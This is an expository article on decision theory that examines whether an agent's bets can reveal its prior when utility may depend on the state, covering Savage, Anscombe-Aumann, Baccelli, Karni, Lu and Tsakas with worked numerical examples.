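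To guarantee this, the draft requires a ranking of every act that gives each consequence some chance of occurring, including acts that no journal offers. This brings back many of the imaginary acts that Jeffrey wanted to avoid. The method also requires acceptance to be worth the same to Eve in every state and at every journal, whereas a dollar was worth three times as much to Rosa in the rain.

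## Assuming that utility is the same in every state

Most people who infer beliefs from bets assume that a prize is worth the same to the bettor whichever state occurs. Under this assumption, someone who prefers a ticket that pays if it rains to one that pays the same prize if it stays dry must think rain is more likely, and a full ranking of acts determines exactly one prior. The axioms of Savage, and later of Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, exclude agents whose preferences among prizes change with the state. They don't establish that utility is the same in every state, because utility can change between states without affecting preferences.

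### How Savage gets probabilities from bets

Suppose someone prefers a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains tomorrow to one that pays 10 dollars if their football team wins. Savage infers that they think rain is more likely than a win. This only works if they would also choose the rain ticket for other prizes. If they preferred the football ticket when the prize was 1,000 dollars, we couldn't say which event they thought more likely.

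Savage's fourth postulate, P4, excludes such reversals. Write $x_Ey$ for the act that yields $x$ if event $E$ occurs and $y$ otherwise. If the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ and $x'$ to $y'$, then for any two events $E$ and $F$, P4 requires that

$$x_Ey\succsim x_Fy\quad\text{exactly when}\quad x'_Ey'\succsim x'_Fy',$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". His third postulate, P3, requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every event that isn't null. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunscreen in rain and sunscreen to an umbrella in dry weather violates P3, though we could avoid the problem here by making the outcomes "staying dry" and "getting sunburnt" instead.

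These postulates give a ranking of events from less to more likely. To turn it into numbers, Savage assumes that we can divide the states into pieces so unlikely that changing what an act yields in any one of them never reverses a strict preference. We can then measure an event by comparing it with groups of small pieces. For example, an agent who thinks a coin is fair regards the 1,024 possible results of ten tosses as equally likely. Suppose they would rather bet on rain than on a list of 614 of these results, but would rather bet on a list of 615 than on rain. Their probability for rain is then between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses give narrower ranges, and only one number lies in all of them.

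Once we know the probabilities, each act is a lottery with known chances. The agent's choices between these lotteries then determine its utility function, apart from its zero and unit.

### How Anscombe and Aumann get them from lotteries

Anscombe and Aumann found a shorter proof in 1963 by allowing the prizes to be lotteries with stated chances. A ranking of such acts determines the product $m(x,s)=p(s)u(x,s)$, apart from a common positive factor and a constant for each state. The constants cancel when we subtract, and the common factor cancels when we divide. Choices therefore determine the ratio

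$$\frac{m(x,s)-m(y,s)}{m(x,t)-m(y,t)}$$

for any two outcomes $x$ and $y$ and any two states $s$ and $t$ in which the agent isn't indifferent between them. If utility is the same in every state, this is

$$\frac{p(s)\,[u(x)-u(y)]}{p(t)\,[u(x)-u(y)]}=\frac{p(s)}{p(t)}.$$

Suppose Irene is watching a race that either Ajax or Bruno will win. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays 10 dollars if Ajax wins and one that gives her a 50% chance of 10 dollars if Bruno wins. Her probability that Ajax wins, multiplied by the utility she would gain from 10 dollars if he did, is therefore half the corresponding product for Bruno. If 10 dollars is worth the same to her whichever horse wins, she thinks Ajax is half as likely to win as Bruno, so her probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3.

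This calculation has to give the same answer for all prizes. Anscombe and Aumann's *monotonicity* axiom ensures that it does. Suppose that in every state, one act yields a lottery that the agent would like at least as much as the other act's lottery if each were certain. The axiom says that the agent must then like the first act at least as much as the second. It follows that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state that isn't null. Since two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and unit, there is some function $v$ for which

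$$m(x,s)=\alpha_s\,v(x)+\beta_s.$$

The ratio for two states is then $\alpha_s/\alpha_t$ whatever the prizes. If Irene wanted a 50% chance on Bruno when the prize was 10 dollars but a 60% chance when it was 20, she would violate the axiom. If she satisfies it, we can divide each $\alpha_s$ by the sum over all states to get numbers that add up to one. These are the only probabilities that fit her choices together with a utility function that doesn't depend on the state.

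But suppose Irene owns Bruno and would be so miserable if he lost that she would enjoy money only half as much. If she thinks the horses are equally likely to win, the ratio is $(0.5\times 0.5)/(0.5\times 1)$, which is again one half. In general, if her utility in state $s$ is $k_sv(x)+c_s$, with $k_s$ positive, then $\alpha_s=p(s)k_s$. The axiom guarantees that the ratio doesn't vary with the prize, but it allows $k_s$ to differ between states. Dividing each $\alpha_s$ by their total therefore gives Irene's probabilities only if we also assume that $k_s$ is the same in every state.

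A person can therefore have state-independent preferences without state-independent utility. Irene always prefers more money to less, and she takes the same risks with it whoever wins. Stronger axioms of the same kind wouldn't help, because both descriptions of her give the same ranking of acts. Baccelli (2021) recounts in *Expected Utility in 3D* that Seidenfeld and his co-authors called the assumption of state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

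### Aumann's letter to Savage

Aumann raised the problem himself eight years after his paper with Anscombe, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze printed in 1987. His example was a man whose wife is gravely ill. We want to learn from the man's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive, but her death might change what money is worth to him.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* quotes Savage's answer that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He seems to have meant it. In June 1971 he wrote a preface for the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the book that had set out his theory. He said that the part on personal probability and utility wouldn't need radical revision, though he would now add less formal arguments to the one from postulates.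 He didn't mention Aumann's problem in the preface.

Many researchers still assume that utility is the same in every state. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, experimental economists usually do so for simplicity. Theorists have proposed several alternatives, but these need data beyond ordinary choices between acts, and none has become standard.

### Four husbands

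*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) turns Aumann's example into four cases. Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his opinion before she decides whether to have it, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result, with prizes of up to 100 dollars. If she lives, $x$ dollars are worth $x$ to him. The cases differ in what the money is worth to him if she dies.

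| Mr. Smith if she dies | Utility of $x$ dollars if she dies | His probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/2 | 9% with a prize of 100 dollars, 25% with a prize of 9 |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | 1/3 | less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every $x$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | $x/2$ | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious Mr. Smith would take fewer risks without his wife's support. His utility for $x$ dollars is $x$ if she lives and $\sqrt{x}$ if she dies, and he gives her death probability 0.5. He violates P4 because his choice between two bets can depend on the size of the prize. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that can happen only if she lives, to which he gives probability 0.1. For a prize of 100 dollars he prefers to bet on the event, since $0.1\times 100=10$ and $0.5\times\sqrt{100}=5$. For a prize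 of 9 dollars he prefers to bet on her death, since $0.1\times 9=0.9$ and $0.5\times\sqrt{9}=1.5$. This reversal at least shows the decision theorist that the bets don't measure belief.

His beliefs are precise and he maximises expected utility, so it would be odd to call him irrational. Baccelli argues that P4 is a condition for Savage's method of measurement to work, not a principle of rationality. De Finetti's earlier method required people to be risk-neutral, whereas Savage's allows any attitude to risk as long as it is the same in every state.

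If his wife died, the ascetic Mr. Smith would give up worldly things and be worse off with money. He still wants money overall because he thinks she will probably live, so $x$ dollars received in either case are worth $\tfrac23x-\tfrac13x=\tfrac13x$ to him. But a ticket that pays a dollar only if she dies is worth $-\tfrac13$, so he prefers a ticket on something impossible, which is worth 0. He makes the same comparisons at any stakes, so he satisfies P4, but he violates P3 because he prefers less money if she dies. Baccelli knew of no earlier work pointing out that P3 can fail while P4 holds. He compares P3 to a rule that every member of a society must share each of the society's preferences, which is much stronger than having society follow its members when they all agree.

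The devastated Mr. Smith satisfies all of Savage's postulates, and nobody could tell from his bets that he thinks his wife might die. His case is like Rosa's, where no prize mattered to her in the storm that would kill her.

The downhearted Mr. Smith also satisfies all the postulates. If his wife died, he would carry on with his life but enjoy everything half as much, as Irene would enjoy money if Bruno lost. Savage's method therefore assigns him a belief that his wife has a two in three chance of survival, when he thinks her chance is one in two. If she would have the operation only if her chance were above 60%, she will have it because of an opinion that her husband doesn't hold. She also couldn't notice the mistake by finding an inconsistency in his bets, as she could with the cautious man's.

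Describing the outcomes more fully doesn't avoid the problem. If the outcome is "100 dollars and my wife is alive" rather than "100 dollars", it already includes what Mr. Smith cares about, and its value needn't depend on anything else. But Savage's theory would then need an act that yields this outcome in the state where she dies. If we leave such acts out, no outcome occurs in both states, so assuming that the same outcome is worth the same in both no longer constrains his preferences. Baccelli makes a similar point about theories that follow Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring belief through preferences before Savage did. Either the problem can't be stated in these theories, because none of their outcomes is available in two states, or they face it too.

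### Probabilities that depend on the bet

Even if utility didn't depend on the state, the prior would be unique only if the agent's probabilities also didn't depend on the act they chose. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli shows that an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms may have different probabilities and different utilities for each act, as long as the differences cancel.

Suppose a superstitious gambler believes that whichever side of a coin he bets on has a 0.8 probability of coming up. He enjoys a dollar won on a coin toss only 0.625 times as much as a certain dollar. A ticket that pays a dollar if his side comes up is therefore worth $0.8\times 0.625=0.5$ certain dollars to him, whichever side he picks. It would be worth the same to someone who thought the coin was fair and enjoyed all dollars equally. We would infer that the gambler's prior for heads is one half, though his probability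 for heads actually depends on which side he bets on.

An agent's probabilities can reasonably depend on how she acts. A manager, for example, may think that a good year for the company is more likely if she works hard, but the effort also lowers her utility. Baccelli argues that once we let an agent's probabilities depend on the act, we should usually let the utilities depend on it too.

### Dollars and yen

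People who assume that utility is state-independent still have to say what has the same utility in every state. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used an example about currencies to show that different answers lead to different priors.

Suppose the economy has three possible states, and a dollar will buy 100 yen in the first, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. Yuki is offered tickets that each pay one dollar in only one of the states, and she values all three tickets equally. An American economist assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in every state and infers that she gives each state a probability of 1/3.

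A Japanese economist offers Yuki tickets in yen. A yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar in the first state, 1/125 in the second and 1/150 in the third, so she values yen tickets for the three states in the ratio 15 to 12 to 10. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her probabilities for the states are in the same ratio.

| State | Yen per dollar | Prior if dollars have constant utility | Prior if yen have constant utility |
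|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

Yuki satisfies the axioms in both currencies. In every state, she prefers more dollars to fewer and more yen to fewer, and for small stakes she values each unit as much as the last. Each economist can therefore apply the theorem and derive a unique prior. They are studying the same choices, because any bet in yen is also a bet in dollars at each state's exchange rate. But the two utility functions can't both be constant across states, and we can't tell from Yuki's choices which of them is, if either.

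With a suitable unit, we can get any prior that is positive in all three states. Suppose a voucher pays 8 dollars in the first state and 1 dollar in each of the others, and we treat it as a constant prize. Yuki values the voucher eight times as much in the first state as in either of the others, so her inferred probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The voucher seems an absurd unit only because we assume that a dollar buys about the same amount in each state. If prices in dollars were eight times as high in the first state, 8 dollars there would buy as much as 1 dollar elsewhere, and the voucher would be the sensible unit.

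We might therefore prefer to measure the prizes by what they can buy. This would settle the economists' argument if a given basket of goods were worth the same to Yuki in every state. It wouldn't be worth the same to Rosa in every state, because she needs her groceries more in a wet week.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, examine the problem in statistics, where people usually treat losses as numbers without units. Suppose a statistician thinks Yuki's three states are equally likely and must choose between two decisions. Decision A loses 3 dollars in the first state and nothing otherwise, while decision B loses 2.50 dollars in the third state and nothing otherwise.

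| Calculation | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, equal probabilities | 1.00 | 0.83 | B |
| Yen, equal probabilities | 100 | 125 | A |
| Yen, probabilities 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270 | 122 | 101 | B |

Switching from dollars to yen reverses the decision if the statistician keeps the same prior, but changing the prior as well restores the original decision. If dollars and the equal prior correctly describe what the statistician wants and believes, the calculation in the last row is also safe to use, although its probabilities aren't the statistician's beliefs.

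### Is the inferred prior what the agent believes?

On one view, constant utility is a convention. We have to split the product somehow, and if the agent satisfies the axioms, we can always split it so that the same utility function applies in every state. This keeps the model simple and doesn't change our predictions of how the agent will choose between acts. Constructivists, as *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes them, go further and hold that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities are only a way of describing patterns in them.

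However, a convention could equally well put all the differences between people into their utilities. Baccelli points out that we could give everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms the same prior, for example one that makes every state equally likely. A meteorologist and someone who had never seen a forecast would then agree about the chance of rain, and we would attribute any difference in their bets to their valuing money differently in wet weather. We would predict their bets just as well. If this still seems a worse description of the two people, we presumably think the usual convention comes closer to what they believe.

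A conventionalist could answer that the usual convention is better because one utility function is simpler than several. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli replies that simplicity normally justifies keeping an assumption that is central to a theory but only roughly true. But no choice between acts could show whether this assumption is even roughly true, since people with constant utility and people like the downhearted Mr. Smith have the same preferences. Economics as a whole doesn't depend on the assumption either. Economists who study insurance routinely let the value of money depend on the buyer's health, which causes no difficulty as long as they aren't trying to measure beliefs. The currency example also shows that "utility is constant" isn't a convention until we choose the currency.

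*Realists* think that beliefs are mental states that exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. If they are right, a representation can predict every choice and still be wrong about what the agent believes. But two representations can use different numbers and still describe the same state of mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* imagines an agent called Bayesia who fits expected utility theory, and describes her preferences in five other ways. Here is how each represents an event to which she gives probability 0.5.

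| Description | Number for the event | How the numbers combine with utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | multiply each by its utility and add |
| Ten times the probability | 5 | as in the standard description |
| Nine times the probability, plus one | 5.5 | multiply each by its utility, subtract that utility, then add |
| Ten to the power of the probability | 3.16 | raise each to the power of its utility and multiply |
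| Different confidence and attitude to risk | 0.71, for example | square the confidence first, then proceed as in the standard description |
| State-dependent utility | anything between 0 and 1 | multiply by utilities that vary with the state |

All six give the same preferences, so a constructivist sees no meaningful difference between them. The strictest realists think that at most one can be right. The paper defends a position in between, *structural realism*, which holds that the first four describe the same beliefs because they keep the pattern of her beliefs and change only the arithmetic. For example, to find the value for "one or the other" of two incompatible events, you add their probabilities but multiply their powers of ten.

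The last two describe people who differ from Bayesia. One is more confident than Bayesia but, unlike her, is cautious about risk, and the two differences cancel out in that person's choices. The other has different tastes and may disagree with Bayesia about which of two events is more likely. On this account, there is a right answer to whether Mr. Smith gives his wife a chance of one half or two thirds, though his bets don't reveal it.

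Realists then need to say what makes the answer right. The paper suggests that beliefs are probably patterns of connections in the brain, and that we identify them by how they normally relate to evidence as well as behaviour. Suppose Mr. Smith has seen a hundred of these operations and half the patients died. If he believes that his wife's chance of survival is one half, he has learned from experience in the normal way. If he believes that it is two thirds, we have to explain why he is more hopeful than his experience warrants. This is a reason to prefer the first description, but it rests on an assumption about how surgeons learn, not on his bets.

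*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* also assumes that people have actual beliefs, and proposes measuring them with bets on something further. It criticises researchers who accept actual beliefs but equate them with the probabilities in the state-independent representation whenever one exists. If a wife's utility really were the same in every state, she wouldn't care whether her paralysed husband recovered. Yet she may satisfy all the axioms and still care a great deal, just as Rosa could hate rain without her bets showing it.

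Nesov, following Wei Dai, thinks that the prior and the utility function are both data that determine an agent's preferences, and that neither is more objective than the other. He rejects the idea that the prior is the factual part of the pair and utility the part that expresses preference. He illustrates this with the Jeffrey-Bolker transformations, which mix probability and utility without changing the ranking of propositions. Once the preferences are given, he says, we can't switch to a probability that seems better founded, because it wouldn't fit them.

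This would change what it means to help someone. The adviser who knew that the true chance of rain was 0.4 kept Rosa's utilities and replaced her prior, as though correcting a mistake. On Nesov's view, the adviser first has to show that Rosa's own preferences support the change. Her preferences may support it if they include how she would bet after hearing from someone she trusts, but the adviser can't assume that they do just because 0.4 is the true chance.

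Nesov limits his claim to cases where we already have the agent's decision procedure. Someone who starts with a world and only a vague idea of how to act in it still has to find out what is likely. Nesov accepts that probability is much more of a separate subject in that case. People seem closer to this second case, since few of us have settled preferences over every possible act.

Whether there is a separate belief to find may also depend on how the agent works. Suppose one betting program estimates the chance of rain from weather records, gets 0.25, and multiplies it by 3, the value it assigns to a dollar when it rains. Another program has only ever stored the product, 0.75. If both adjust the product in the same way after each forecast, they will always place the same bets. But only the first has an estimate of the chance of rain that we could check against the records. We could attribute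 an estimate to the second only by adding an assumption of our own. Mr. Smith seems to be more like the first program, because he can tell his wife how often patients survive the operation without thinking about money.

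## Choices that can separate beliefs from utilities

Bets on the weather don't reveal Rosa's prior because a change in how much she values a dollar when it rains can cancel any change in her probability of rain. To separate the two, an observer needs choices that depend on probabilities in a way that no change in utilities could reproduce. The fact that probabilities add up to one can be enough, provided the agent can act to change them.

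### Effort that changes the odds

Marta grows apples. She thinks the probability of a good harvest is 0.5 if she takes the season easy and 0.8 if she works hard. A buyer offers her contracts that pay one amount after a good harvest and another after a bad one. An observer learns how she ranks every combination of contract and effort. Each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, and we assume for now that a dollar is worth the same to her whether the harvest is good or bad.

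We can try the change that worked for Rosa, doubling the weight of a good harvest and halving the value of a dollar after one.

| | Easy season | Hard season |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's probabilities of a good and a bad harvest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Weights after doubling the first | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.6, 0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| New probabilities | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.11 |
| Value to Marta of 90 dollars whatever the harvest | 90 | 90 |
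| Value of the same 90 dollars under the new pair | 60 | 50 |

Within each season, the new pair gives the same ranking of contracts as Marta's. But we had to divide by 1.5 for one season and 1.8 for the other, so the comparison between seasons has changed. If Marta dislikes hard work, we could try to cancel the difference of 10 by supposing she dislikes it less than we thought. But if the contract pays 180 dollars, the difference is 20, so no fixed adjustment for effort will cancel it for every contract.

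The observer can also work out Marta's prior directly. Suppose she is indifferent between a hard season under one contract and an easy season under another. If we add a dollar to what the first contract pays after a good harvest, we have to add 1.60 dollars to what the second pays after a good harvest to make her indifferent again. If we do the same with the payments after a bad harvest, 40 cents is enough. Neither figure depends on how much she values money after a good harvest relative to a bad one, because each compares dollars that she receives after the same kind of harvest. If $q$ is her probability of a good harvest in an easy season, her probabilities in a hard season are therefore $1.6q$ and $0.4(1-q)$. They have to add up to one:

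$$1.6q+0.4(1-q)=1,$$

which gives $q=0.5$. The observer didn't need to know what effort really does to apple trees. Marta could be quite wrong about it, and the calculation would still give her own probabilities.

Edi Karni generalizes this argument in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*. The prior is unique if every way of reweighting the states gives different totals for at least two actions. Two levels of effort can't meet this condition when there are three possible harvests. For example, if a middling harvest has probability 0.3 at both levels of effort, doubling its weight gives a total of 1.3 for each. Without other information, the observer would need to see at least three levels of effort.

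Karni's agents also receive signals before they act, which lets the observer learn which state they want. Suppose Marta would take pride in a good harvest, and that pride is worth 10 dollars to her. Hard work raises the probability of a good harvest by 0.3, so pride makes hard work worth 3 dollars more to her. Her choices so far would look the same if she felt no pride but disliked hard work 3 dollars less. Now suppose she hears that a frost is coming, and that hard work would then raise the probability by only 0.1. Pride now adds only 1 dollar, while her dislike of hard work hasn't changed, so the news makes her less willing to work.

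Only a contract that pays 10 dollars more after a bad harvest than after a good one would keep the news from affecting her willingness to work. She is then equally well off after either harvest, so she has only the effort to consider. Karni calls this a *constant utility bet*. Savage had to assume that a fixed sum of money was such a bet, whereas Karni can find out from the agent's choices whether it is.

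Jacques Drèze had already proposed using the agent's influence in 1961, with a method that doesn't require the observer to see the effort. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Marta will receive 100 dollars after a good harvest or 100 dollars after a bad one. Hard work raises the chance of a good harvest from 50 to 80 percent but costs her the equivalent of 10 dollars. If she hears the result only after the harvest, her chance of being paid is one half whatever she does, so she doesn't work hard and the arrangement is worth 50 dollars. If she hears it in the spring, she can work hard when a good harvest pays, which is worth $80-10=70$, and not when a bad one does, which is worth 50. The average is 60, so she would pay up to 10 dollars to hear early. Drèze dropped Anscombe and Aumann's axiom that made the timing of the toss irrelevant, and took a preference for hearing early as a sign that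 the agent expects to influence the state.

All of this requires a dollar to be worth as much to Marta after a hard season as after an easy one. If she enjoys money 1.2 times as much when she has worked for it, the new pair in the table fits again, because $50\times 1.2=60$. Her choices can't rule this out. Karni gets a unique prior by assuming that the agent's utility is the value of the payment plus a separate term for the action. This assumption is easier to believe than that a dollar is worth the same in every state. But Baccelli argues that if probabilities depend on the act, utilities usually should too, which counts against it.

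An insurer might know exactly how its customers rank policies and still attribute the wrong probabilities and utilities to them. Karni points out that when the insurer revises a policy in response to new information, the new policy may be acceptable to customers but no longer give them a reason to take care.

### Choices after private forecasts

Rosa can't influence the rain, and nobody can influence something that has already happened. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) reports that most researchers thought the problem could be solved only for agents who can influence the state, and argues that this is wrong. One alternative is to watch how often an agent makes each choice after receiving information that the observer doesn't see.

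Suppose Rosa hears a private forecast every morning that, like the one she and Dan heard before, is right 80% of the time. If it rains on a quarter of days, as she believes, she hears "rain" on 35% of mornings, whereas Dan would expect 50%. On those mornings she will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar in rain, and on the others up to 20 cents. An observer who knows the forecasts' accuracy can therefore solve $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.35$ and find that Rosa's prior is 0.25.

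An observer who doesn't know the accuracy can compare these mornings with mornings on which Rosa hears no forecast, when she will pay up to 50 cents. Rosa updates by Bayes' rule, so the average of her probabilities after forecasts must equal her prior. The observer can try different guesses about how much a dollar is worth to her in rain relative to dry weather, and see which guesses meet this condition.

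| Relative value of a dollar in rain | Her probability of rain without a forecast | Her average probability after forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The two columns agree only if the ratio is 3. A redefinition fails here because it changes each probability by a different amount, and so changes their average.

Lu (2016), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, proves that the frequencies of an agent's choices can completely reveal its private information if its utility doesn't depend on the state. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, lets utility depend on the state. The observer can then recover both beliefs and utilities from two sets of choices, if the agent was strictly better informed for one than for the other. One set is enough if the observer knows how the agent's signals work. Lu suggests using these results to look for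 bias in hiring, lending and medical advice, where the same person makes many similar decisions.

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent is right about how often each signal arrives. How often Rosa hears "rain" depends on the weather, not on her beliefs. Suppose it rains on 40% of days, but she still thinks it rains on 25%. She will hear "rain" on 44% of mornings. Because $0.8\times 0.4+0.2\times 0.6=0.44$, an observer who knows the forecasts' accuracy will infer that her prior is 0.4, which is the actual frequency of rain, instead of 0.25. The comparison with mornings without forecasts gives the same wrong prior, and a relative value of 1.5 for a dollar in rain.

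The observer could look for such mistakes by also recording the weather. The working paper *Random Choice and Private Information* (2015) gives a test of whether an agent's beliefs match what happens, but again only for utility that doesn't depend on the state. Even if Rosa were right about the climate, it would rain on only 57% of the days on which she paid up to 80 cents. Her beliefs would appear badly wrong under the test, even though they were correct, because she needs money more in the rain.

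### Knowledge, blame and attention

Choice frequencies can also separate what an agent knows from other reasons for its behaviour. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a doctor who decides which treatments to make available, receives a private report about the patient, and then chooses a treatment. She expects people to compare her choice afterwards with the treatment that turned out to be best. She values a set of treatments at its expected benefit, minus $K$ times the amount by which that benefit falls short of what she could expect with perfect hindsight. The number $K$ measures how much she minds the scrutiny.

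In their example, there are two equally common types of patient. The doctor's report raises her probability for one type to 0.6 or lowers it to 0.4. An experimental treatment would help the first type a lot and harm the second. If $K$ is above one third, she prefers not to have it available, even though she would sometimes use it to good effect. But a doctor who knows more and minds scrutiny more can have the same preferences:

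| | Usual treatments only | Experimental treatment added |
|---|---|---|
| Report only: expected benefit | 6 | 6.5 |
| Report only: shortfall from hindsight | 2 | 3.5 |
| Value if $K=0.5$ | 5 | 4.75 |
| A one in four chance of learning the type exactly: expected benefit | 6.5 | 7.375 |
| The same: shortfall from hindsight | 1.5 | 2.625 |
| Value if $K=1$ | 5 | 4.75 |

These two doctors agree on the value of every set of treatments, because the extra knowledge offsets the extra dislike of scrutiny. Cheung and Wang prove that one of the pairs that fit such preferences has both the least information and the lowest $K$, and that preferences over sets reveal only this minimal pair.

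To find the actual pair, the observer also has to see how often the doctor chooses each treatment. Scrutiny doesn't affect this choice, because once the set is fixed, the hindsight standard is the same whatever she picks. If we offered both doctors a treatment that was worth the risk only when they were at least 90% sure of the type, the first would never use it and the second sometimes would. The frequencies therefore reveal the doctor's information, and her preferences over sets then reveal $K$. But Cheung and Wang assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, so their result doesn't apply to someone like Rosa.

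Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who decide how much to find out before they choose. Finding out costs effort, which they measure as $\lambda$ times the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the options are really worth $v_1,v_2,\ldots$ to someone, the probability that they choose option $j$ is

$$P_j(v)=\frac{P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}{\sum_k P_k^0\,e^{v_k/\lambda}},$$

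where $P_j^0$ is the probability, judged by their prior, that they will end up choosing $j$.

Suppose a shopper comparing two phone plans chooses the first 75% of the time when they are equally good. The odds are 3 to 1 because her prior favours the first plan and she doesn't check carefully enough to overcome it. If the second plan is better by an amount $\lambda$, the formula divides these odds by $e\approx 2.7$, to about 1.1 to 1. A different prior would change the 3 to 1 odds, but not the factor of 2.7. The observer can therefore measure differences in value, in units of $\lambda$, without knowing the prior.

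The odds at one set of prices contain very little information about the prior, which covers every possible quality of both plans. Kristensen and Zhu show that with enough variation in what the shopper already knows, such as the prices, an observer can recover the whole prior even if it is wrong, as long as shoppers don't differ in ways the observer can't see. If they do, the observer can still recover how the observed features affect value, but can recover the prior only if it is close to the true distribution. For instance, some shoppers may choose the first plan because they expect better coverage, and others because they like its logo. The results also depend on the formula for the cost of attention.

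### Betting on something else

Tsakas (2025) objects in *Belief identification by proxy* that Lu's method relies on choice frequencies, which are no use for an event that happens only once. The recovery of the woman's paralysed husband, for example, cannot be repeated over many years to see whether it happens 35% of the time. Tsakas proposes instead to ask her to bet on something she has no stake in.

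Suppose her husband is taking part in a trial of a new drug. She knows he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. We offer her bets on whether he got the drug. One bet counts only if he recovers, and we cancel it and return her money if he doesn't. Another counts only if he stays paralysed. She may value money much more if he recovers, but this doesn't affect either bet, because all the money in each bet changes hands in the same state of his health.

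Suppose her bets show that she would give the drug a probability of 0.8 if he recovered and 0.4 if he didn't. Let $\lambda$ now be her probability that he will recover. Her overall probability that he got the drug has to be the announced 0.5, so

$$0.8\lambda+0.4(1-\lambda)=0.5,$$

and $\lambda=0.25$. We can now fill in the joint probabilities.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
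| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

But we want to know what probability of recovery she would have assigned if there had been no trial. A placebo does nothing, so this is her probability of recovery given that he got the placebo, which is $0.05/0.5=0.1$.

If we instead assigned her a probability of 0.5 for recovery, her conditional bets would imply an overall probability of 0.6 for the drug. No change in how much she values money could bring the drug's probability back to 0.5.

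Tsakas calls the treatment a *proxy* for the husband's health, and generalises the example to any finite number of states $s_1,\ldots,s_K$ and a proxy with values $t$. The equation becomes

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{k}\pi(s_k)\,\pi(t\mid s_k)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

The left side is the announced probability, and the conditional bets provide $\pi(t\mid s_k)$. By the theorem, these equations determine the agent's prior exactly when the $K$ conditional distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The proxy must therefore have at least as many possible values as there are states. With two states, the proxy only has to depend on the state. If the wife thought the drug was useless, she would put the probability that he received it at 0.5 whether or not he recovered, and every $\lambda$ would solve the equation.

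The theorem has three further conditions, which bets can't establish. The agent must have no stake in the proxy once the state is fixed. Her probabilities for the proxy must match the announced ones. And there must be an *uninformative event*, a set of proxy values such that learning the proxy's value was in the set would leave her with the belief she would have had if we had never mentioned the proxy. In the trial, this event is getting the placebo, provided the husband doesn't know about the trial and so can't get better from hope alone.

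Which event is uninformative depends on the proxy. Tsakas also considers a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery. The wife doesn't know whether her husband has it, and nobody has intervened, so the belief we want is the one she holds before learning anything about the gene. If her bets on the gene gave the same figures, 0.8 and 0.4, her prior would be 0.25 rather than 0.1.

For a third proxy, we tell the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing. The 50% has to be the probability she accepts after hearing the prediction. Suppose instead that she thought an expert and a charlatan equally likely before she heard it. Suppose also that her prior for recovery is 0.1, that an expert is always right, and that a charlatan predicts recovery half the time. The prediction then lowers her probability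 for an expert to $0.05/0.30$, or 17%, because experts rarely predict recovery in such cases. An analyst who still used 50% would conclude that her prior was 0.5 instead of 0.1.

The method is also sensitive to small errors in the bets. If the wife's figure of 0.80 were measured as 0.75, we would infer a prior of 14% instead of 10%, and if her 0.40 were measured as 0.45, we would infer 6%. A drug with a weaker effect would make this worse, because the two conditional probabilities would be closer together. People also find it hard to reason backwards from a recovery to its cause. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* suggests measuring how people depart from Bayes' rule in other tasks and using that to correct their answers.

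A hidden stake in the proxy can cause an equally large error. Suppose the drug has a lasting side effect that makes money worth half as much to the wife when her husband recovers on the drug as when he recovers on the placebo. Her bets would then suggest a probability of 0.67 that he had the drug, given that he recovered, and we would infer a prior of 25%. In an earlier version, *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) proves that choices can sometimes show that a proxy is unsuitable but can never confirm that it is suitable.

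We still have to assume that utility doesn't depend on some variable, but we can choose which one. We can much more easily believe that a wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, once she knows whether he has recovered, than that she doesn't care whether he recovers. Tsakas compares this to *instrumental variables*, a method economists use when the cause they are studying may be related to other things that affect the outcome. They look for another variable that affects the cause and is more plausibly unrelated to those other things.

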